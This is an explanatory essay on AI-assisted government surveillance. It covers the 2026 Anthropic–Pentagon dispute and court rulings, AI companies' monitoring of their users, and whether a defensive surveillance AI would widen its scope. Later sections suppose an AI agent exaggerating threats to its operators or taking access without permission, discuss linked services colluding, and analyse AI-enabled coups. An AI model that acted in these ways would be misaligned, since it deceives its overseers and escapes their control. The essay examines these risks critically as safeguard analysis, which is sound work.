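| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 35 million | 35 million |
| Work per message | 10 seconds | 200 tokens |
| Work per day | 97,000 hours | 7 billion tokens |
| Assumed price | $50 an hour | $1 to $10 per million tokens |
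| Cost per day | $4.9 million | $7,000 to $70,000 |

The human column is equivalent to about 12,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Two hundred tokens would cover a short message, brief instructions and a one-line summary. On these assumptions, the model is roughly 70 to 700 times cheaper than the analysts.

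An agency can now afford to have every message read, which was previously impractical. This would not save the NSA $4.9 million a day, because it never paid 12,000 people to do that reading. It would still need people to check the results. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 35,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at five minutes each would occupy about 360 analysts.

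Models can also link records that reveal little on their own. Agencies can buy location and browsing records without a warrant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, warned that AI could assemble such records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

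Amodei was writing during a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

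In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It defended the one on surveillance by arguing that Congress had not written existing law with AI in mind, and that Claude might gather more information about US persons than the user intended. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

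Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, DW reported. But Dario Amodei's example of what Anthropic feared was the purchase of Americans' records, which he said current law allowed. If the Pentagon did not count analyzing lawfully bought data as mass surveillance, both men could be right about the law and still disagree about what the contract should forbid.

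Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

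### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its terms constrained the Pentagon beyond what the law required. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

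Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company had told the Pentagon it would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic denied seeking any role in operational decisions, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation in question.

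AFPI, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, argued that a company may refuse the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, limits on surveillance should come from Congress and from officials who answer to voters. Anthropic replied that Congress had not yet caught up with the technology.

Anthropic had only a limited veto over how the Pentagon used Claude. The district court found that the limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an official's admission.

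### The rulings of August and September 2026

Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. She did not believe they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

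On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

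The two courts applied different laws. Lin's case concerned a statute about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 act that covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that a supplier's good intentions made no difference. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The majority accepted Lin's reading of the narrower statute. It answered the point that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model by saying that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that the company shapes each one in training.

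The courts did conflict on free speech. Lin thought the government had retaliated against a critic, while the appeals court majority thought it had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

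Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, but the surviving designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. Both cases are about the power to exclude a supplier, so a final decision may not settle how far the Pentagon can use AI to monitor Americans.

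### What other companies agreed to

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order, after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, but only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, so the clause added little to the law.

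After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stricter wording on 2 March, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Company | Term on surveillance of Americans | Company's means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused by the Pentagon) | No mass surveillance of Americans | None beyond the contract |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data; the NSA would need a new agreement | Runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |
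| Google (as reported) | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No veto; must help adjust safety filters on request |

On paper, OpenAI's terms cover Amodei's example of purchased data, and the company can check for violations in a way Anthropic could not. The weak point in the terms is the word "intentionally". Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on deliberate surveillance would affect Americans whose information turns up incidentally in a large dataset. Incidental collection under Section 702 raises the same problem.

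OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law could not loosen its limits. But that might not protect against a secret reinterpretation of an existing law. Between 2006 and 2013, for example, a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful purposes" would have had little basis for objecting to work on the bulk phone records, because the FISA court had approved the collection.

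Google's wording, which eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* took from a report by The Information, is looser. It could be read as permitting domestic mass surveillance as long as people oversee it. Google told 9to5Google that it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for such surveillance without appropriate human oversight, which can be read the same way.

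By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the limits in these contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot compare most of the contracts with the terms Anthropic wanted.

### How AI companies monitor their users

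AI companies also monitor their own customers to stop them from using models to plan violence, develop weapons or attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. These include classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as threats, and reasoning models, which can assess a message in context. Other tools compare files with known harmful material or look for blocked terms.

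When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read the exchange and the messages around it, and look for any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI tells the police when it believes there is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to other people. Its list of banned uses is much broader and includes "illicit activity" in general, so a user can lose an account over conduct that OpenAI would not report.

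OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. In June 2025 its software flagged an account and staff closed it, but they saw no credible and imminent plan and did not report the user. That person later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canadian ministers that the company had since made its criteria "more flexible", so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules.

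OpenAI also promised the ministers direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which its software raises an alert. The shooter had opened a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI has also extended the monitoring to users' own safety. Since autumn 2025 it has been able to alert parents whose account is linked to a teenager's if its software and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. In April 2026 it was planning a similar feature for adults, which would notify a person the user had chosen, and was training ChatGPT to detect warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation.

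OpenAI has widened its reporting so that it can now refer more users to the police and alert people it would not have alerted before. The aim is still to prevent serious harm, and OpenAI announced the changes itself, which is very different from reinterpreting surveillance law in secret. It is also easy to see why the ministers wanted the changes. But OpenAI gave no figures in the letter or the April policy for how many conversations its staff read, how many users it reported or how many of those reports proved mistaken. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether lowering the threshold leads police to more dangerous people or mostly sends them to the homes of people who were venting or writing fiction.

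Less is public about the monitoring of Claude. According to the district court, the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Amodei says Anthropic has shut down Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to misuse the model. Such filters also make mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic helped fix the problem. Claude Gov records only a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. The company could therefore monitor an ordinary customer more closely than it could monitor the Pentagon.

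### AI on intercepted and purchased data

Government use of language models for intelligence work is well established. Amodei listed "intelligence analysis" first among the uses of Claude at national security agencies. The Pentagon said its May agreements would "streamline data synthesis" and improve "situational understanding", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. Those phrases could describe combining satellite images with supply reports, or intercepted messages with purchased location records. In April 2026, news reports cited by Lin said the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, even though the government had labelled the company a security risk.

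EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) states that the government wants to use AI on Americans' information from data brokers and from Section 702, but it gives no example of an agency doing so. The ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States when agencies apply AI to the immense datasets they hold. These fears are reasonable, given what agencies have bought and how FBI staff once searched Section 702 data. However, they concern what officials might do, and Parnell's public denial counts against them.

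Existing safeguards might not reveal such a change. ODNI's yearly statistics count searches that use an American's name or identifier. A model asked to summarise all of a foreign target's correspondence would include his American cousin's messages without anyone typing the cousin's name, so the statistics might miss it. The FISA court's unpublished March 2026 opinion reportedly treats filters with a similar result as searches for Americans. If so, the court might treat such a summary the same way.

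## Would an AI system given surveillance access for defence widen in the same way?

Agencies and AI companies have so far applied language models mainly to data they already held. Two works from 2019 considered a much larger step, using AI to watch for catastrophes and protect the world from them. They addressed different dangers, but both predicted that this protection would need extensive surveillance, and neither claimed to have found a way to limit that surveillance to its purpose.

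### Two proposals for defence by AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. He expected developers to build many separate services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, that together could do everything a superintelligent agent could. Somebody might still build a dangerous agent, but by then the rest of the world would have AI of similar quality and could use it for defence.

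In Drexler's sketch of such a defence, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations biased in the attackers' favour, to find out what a defence needs. Governments or other builders would then deploy it before any threat appeared, with far more resources than an attacker could gather, and keep surveillance and physical security measures running. The surveillance would aim to put a reliable upper limit on the physical harm any untrustworthy actor could do. Inspectors could therefore ignore a group with violent opinions and no dangerous equipment.

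That sounds narrower than reading everyone's messages, but an upper limit is reliable only if the inspectors have missed nothing. If they have seen nine of a group's ten warehouses, they don't know what the group can build. Government lawyers reasoned similarly in 2006, when they argued that tracing terrorists' contacts required nearly everyone's phone records. Drexler wanted mild measures and limits no stricter than necessary. He acknowledged that his sketch left open how to enforce the rules, what constitutional order would support them, and how the world would reach that arrangement.

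In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of punishment would not save that world, because a few people would use the bomb even if it meant dying. The authorities would have to watch everyone in order to notice the preparations and intervene in time.

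Bostrom illustrated this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate images, and the officers are themselves monitored for abuse by other people and programs. Bostrom calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

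In the paper, he gave one reason for such a system but left open whether, on balance, governments should build it. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also listed the system's dangers. A despot could use it to prevent a revolt, an intolerant majority could use it to find people with unpopular beliefs, and anyone who felt permanently on the record might stop saying anything unusual. He thought a society might also drift into near-total monitoring without any emergency, because each year it became a little easier and more convenient.

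### The argument from precedent

Critics of such a defence can point to what happened in the United States after 2001. Their argument has five premises:

1. Access granted for defence creates a capability that can serve many other purposes.
2. Once the access exists, each further use is cheap.
3. Overseers know less about the system than its operators do.
4. New threats keep arriving, and each supplies a reason to extend it.
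5. Withdrawing access is hard once agencies depend on it.

If these premises are right, surveillance by a defensive AI will probably widen even if its builders are honest and each extension is legal and wise. The premises describe tendencies, though, and the American evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The use of air passenger data supports the claim that access granted for one purpose can serve others. Airlines supplied the data for checks against a terrorist watch list, and in 2025 officials began using it to find people facing deportation. The main phone records database is a partial counterexample. Apart from the searches concerning Iran, its use stayed close to counterterrorism for nine years. NSA staff repeatedly broke the court's rules, but they did so while looking for terrorists.

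A language model is more general than either system. Call records don't contain conversations, so even someone who misuses them can't learn from them what was said. But if a model reads messages for signs of an attack, an official could have it look for strike organisers by changing a sentence in its instructions. The main limit on such a system is the data it can reach, so a model connected only to orders for synthetic DNA cannot find strike organisers, whatever its instructions.

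Bostrom's cost estimate shows why further uses would be tempting. He expected the Panopticon to save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because the police could use it to nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. His argument about preventing catastrophe supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but ordinary law enforcement also covers drug use and immigration offences. A finance ministry might approve the system for reasons its original defenders never gave.

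Agencies can make it harder again to use surveillance data for further purposes. FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, as the bureau tightened its rules and Congress, from 2024, required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search. Some of the deterrent was probably the paperwork, which would be less of an obstacle to an AI because a model can write a plausible justification in seconds. A defensive AI would need a limit that software cannot remove, such as a daily cap on the number of people whose records it may open.

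Overseers' ignorance also explains only part of the expansion. FISA judges learned about the NSA's alert list and its bundled internet data only after years of collection. But Congress knew that agents were using secret-search warrants mostly in drug cases, and it added drugs to Section 702 after a public debate. Better-informed overseers would have prevented some of the expansion and approved the rest. A neural network would be harder for them to oversee, since even its developers often cannot explain why it flagged one message and not another. Drexler accepted that such systems might remain opaque, and proposed controlling the information that goes in and comes out.

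Officials extended surveillance to new threats, moving from terrorists to foreign hackers and then to drug traffickers. They have occasionally reversed an extension, as when the NSA stopped using Stellar Wind against Iraq's intelligence service after about a year. The case for expecting this kind of widening is unusually strong for a general defensive AI. Bostrom wanted a general capacity because narrower measures might miss a danger that nobody had foreseen. If a legislature approved a system to deal with any future threat, later officials could extend it almost indefinitely without exceeding its approved purpose, and there would be no boundary against which to measure drift.

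False alarms would add to the pressure to widen surveillance. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy. Suppose exactly one in a million would, and an AI system monitors 340 million Americans and detects all 340 plotters. The number of innocent people it flags depends on how often it mistakes an innocent person for a plotter.

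| Chance of wrongly flagging a person | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | 1 |

If one person in a million is a plotter, a system that is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent people still produces about a thousand false alarms for each plotter. Its operators can raise the threshold and risk missing a real attack, or they can gather more information about everyone flagged. After an attack, they would struggle to defend having raised the threshold. FBI agents faced this problem on a smaller scale with tips from Stellar Wind.

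The claim that withdrawal is hard is the weakest of the five. The government ended the bulk collection of phone and internet metadata, the phone records system that followed, and the collection of messages "about" a target. Most of these had shown little value or caused constant compliance problems. Section 702, which was much more useful, grew. It is reasonable for a useful defence to last longer than a useless one, but its usefulness can also make it harder to end practices attached to it, such as the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans.

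Surveillance would be even harder to withdraw in Bostrom's scenario. If someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city and nobody finds a technology to protect against it, the vulnerability would remain and the monitoring would have to be permanent.

The precedent therefore suggests that an AI system would probably widen if it had broad access and an open-ended purpose and proved useful. A system that received only one kind of data for a defined threat would have much less room to widen, and officials might well close it if it proved useless.

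### Services without goals, and agents with them

Drexler's preference for AI services over agents addresses the fear that an AI system will pursue power by itself. The American precedent still applies, because those surveillance systems had no goals either, yet they grew beyond their original purpose. Drexler acknowledged the general point in his preface, writing that if the choices of AI systems prove manageable, attention shifts to what people choose to do with them.

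Suppose an agency runs a service that flags preparations for terrorism, using a written definition that the agency's lawyers maintain. A new president signs a memorandum that associates terrorism with certain political opinions, as President Trump did in September 2025. The lawyers revise the definition, and the next morning the service starts flagging people who raise money for lawful protest groups. The service is following its instructions correctly, and no engineer has changed its code. A human analyst given the same instruction might have objected, worked slowly or called a journalist.

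Training could widen the service's scope in a way that is harder to notice. Drexler expected developers to improve services by pooling experience from many deployments. If operators keep marking alerts about protests as useful, and developers train the next version on those ratings, that version will produce more such alerts even though nobody decided it should. Drexler also warned that linked services might begin to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to, and thought the conditions for preventing this needed further study.

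An agent with a lasting goal of preventing attacks creates a separate risk. More data will usually help it, so it has a reason to seek more access whatever its operators want. It might exaggerate a threat to persuade them, or take the access without permission. Surveillance history offers almost no evidence on how likely this is, because people made every decision to widen the American programmes. Drexler replied that a system with a bounded task need not develop such aims, and that developers can make collusion difficult by having differing AI systems check one another.

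The remedies for these two risks conflict. A perfectly obedient service needs strict limits on the people who command it. A system that refuses improper orders protects the public from bad commanders, but its developers must first give it a standard for deciding what is improper, and they may get that standard wrong. Governments may also not want to buy such a system. In September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could treat reliance on Claude as a security risk, partly because of the model's built-in refusals.

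### From monitoring to control

Preventing an attack requires someone to act on what the system finds. In Bostrom's Panopticon, the officer who reviews a recording can also send a drone or order an arrest. Drexler imagined security services with overwhelming advantages in gathering intelligence and in deploying machines that can act physically. A government that controlled such a system could use it against its opponents as well as terrorists.

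Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why AI might make this easier. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The researchers were most concerned about AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's head, systems with secret loyalties planted by an insider, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

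A defensive surveillance system could help at each stage of such a takeover. Its controller could find out which generals, judges and journalists were likely to resist, and then revise the definition of a threat to include them. If the system also directed drones or police robots, the controller could act against those people without asking human officers who might refuse.

Human refusal mattered in the American case. President Bush gave up part of Stellar Wind in 2004 because senior officials were ready to resign, and Snowden later exposed the phone records programme. Both were possible because the surveillance took many people to run. If AI did most of the analysis, a much smaller staff could run a larger programme, and fewer people would be in a position to object or tell anyone.

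The American record does not support the last step, from surveillance to a seizure of power, because the programmes widened over twenty-five years and nobody used them to stage a coup. The danger that Davidson and his colleagues described depends on AI replacing the people who carry out orders, and surveillance alone does not replace them.

This is a reason to separate detection from force. The organisation that runs the monitoring could pass on alerts but not command the police or military machines that respond. Davidson and his colleagues also recommended that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to carry out a coup. Separation slows the response, and Bostrom feared that the world might have only hours to respond to some discoveries. Drexler thought that machine speed mattered mostly for tactical responses and that people could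 still choose the strategy at their own pace. An automatic system could then block a DNA order at once, for example, while any arrest would be left to a person outside the monitoring agency.

### Objections to the precedent

The most notorious surveillance programmes of one country are a biased sample. Journalists and historians write more about surveillance that went wrong than about narrow systems that did their job for thirty years. Some systems also widen with no obvious harm. The operators of the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests, for example, now share its data with tsunami warning centres. But the sample could also understate the risk, because it omits programmes that widened without a leak, and a country without the independent courts and free press of the United States might do worse. The sample shows that drift can happen in a democracy with legal controls, but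 it is not enough to estimate the probability that the next system will drift.

A more practical objection is that engineers can restrict and log software more strictly than managers can supervise staff. An AI analyst does not look up a former girlfriend out of curiosity, and its operators can record every file it opens. NSA software stopped analysts from tracing a fourth hop. But software enforces a rule as its designers understand it, and if they are wrong, it can break the actual rule on a scale no human analyst could match. The NSA's alert-list system checked thousands of unapproved numbers every day because its designers had misunderstood, or never received, the court's condition.

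The most promising objection is that security may not need general access. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposed "structured transparency", which means designing information flows so that an inspector learns the answer to an agreed question and little else. Bostrom had mentioned the same idea in 2019 as a way to make a surveillance system harder to misuse.

Screening DNA orders shows how its components could fit together. Each company that makes synthetic DNA keeps its own order records, and an AI system inside the company compares new orders with a list of dangerous sequences. A filter rejects any other query, so an official could not use the system to find out which customers belong to a political party. The system reports matches without customers' names and can send no more than, say, twenty reports a week. Two independent bodies must agree before an investigator sees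 a name, and either can withdraw its permission.

Congress tried a simple version in 2015, when it left phone records with the companies, but searches on 11 targets in 2018 still returned records involving more than 19 million phone numbers. The law limited where a search could start and how far it could extend, but not how much data it could return. A limit on output, of the kind Drexler proposed, would have forced the NSA either to narrow its requests or to explain why it needed so much.

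Structured transparency works best when somebody can describe the threat in advance. Bostrom worried mainly about inventions that do not exist yet, and nobody can write a filter for those. Drexler's answer included AI that discovers suspicious patterns, but a system free to look for any pattern needs much of the general access that the design was meant to avoid. He also recognised that these systems could need too much computing power or make errors, and that people might not trust them. The approach therefore weakens the argument from precedent much more for known dangers, such as dangerous viruses, than for unknown ones.

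### Safeguards judged by the record

Bostrom considered building a powerful system in advance and leaving most of its abilities switched off until an emergency. He acknowledged that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch them on. He suggested that the system should operate only with the consent of several independent parties. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm conditions might still be safer than one rushed during a crisis, and the hurried, secret start of Stellar Wind supports this last point.

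Limits on the purposes for which data can be used have worked better when built into software than when staff had to remember them, as the FBI's change to its default search settings showed. Software limits can still leave gaps. NSA analysts, for example, could search the phone programme's stored results without meeting its suspicion test. A rule for a defensive AI would have to cover the summaries the model writes and any later model trained on the data.

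Drexler pointed out that engineers can already prove mathematically that some operating systems meet their security specifications. A similar proof could show that an AI system cannot open files outside its permissions, but someone still has to set those permissions. If the agency operating the system can change them alone, the restriction lasts only as long as the agency wants it to. An outside party would therefore have to approve any change, and its members would need protection from removal. President Trump disabled the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025 by removing three of its members, and he could have done the same to a board that had to approve such changes.

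An AI system with surveillance access needs complete query logs. Auditors could check the FBI's ordinary searches but not its use of a filter for a target's contacts, which was not logged. Logging only the questions that officials ask a language model would leave a similar gap, because one request to summarise a target's messages can expose hundreds of other people. The log should also record whose data the model read, what it reported, and which version and instructions it was using. An independent auditor needs a copy that the agency cannot edit. Logs are good evidence that someone broke a rule, but they would not have stopped the drug searches, the immigration work or anything else that officials had openly authorised.

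**Published legal interpretations.** Secrecy protected the government's reading of "relevant" for seven years. The Congressional Research Service notes that redacted FISA court opinions now often appear within several months, but the government kept the opinion of March 2026 secret past its deadline while collection continued under it. A stronger rule would bar the government from using a new interpretation before publishing it. Officials would object that publication could reveal their methods to an enemy. The rule could let them withhold targets and technical details, but if they cannot state even the legal rule in public, legislators have good reason to refuse them the power.

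The FISA court's outside advisers could find faults in written procedures, but not in systems that an agency had misdescribed. An opposing advocate who could only read the agency's account of a defensive AI would have the same weakness. It would be more useful to give the advocate a working test copy and engineers to try to misuse it. Drexler proposed contests between simulated attackers and defenders to find gaps in security. The same method could show whether an official can make the system search for journalists, without anyone having to trust the agency's description.

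Demands for evidence of their value helped to end both bulk metadata programmes. A defence against very rare catastrophes is harder to test, because years without stopping one prove little. Testers could plant simulated plots, such as a series of suspicious laboratory orders, without telling the operators, then count how many the system finds and how many innocent people it flags. A real plotter may behave differently from a simulated one, so a good score wouldn't guarantee that the system works, but a bad score would give officials a reason to close it before an attack. Each use needs its own test, because otherwise officials will use success against one threat to excuse failure against the others.

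**Access should actually end when its authorization expires.** Section 702 of FISA expired in June 2026, but its transition clause lets collection continue until March 2027. The lapse also removed some protections. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had set all of Sections 702 to 705 to expire, including the requirement for a court order to target an American abroad.

A defensive AI's access could expire on a fixed date, when its credentials would stop working and the agency would lose both the stored data and the incoming feed. The rules protecting the public would stay in force. Officials would also need a narrower power to fall back on, such as individual court orders, so that legislators would not have to choose between full surveillance and none. An emergency might justify a short extension, but the law would have to limit repeat extensions, or thirty days could turn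 into five years, as happened with Stellar Wind.
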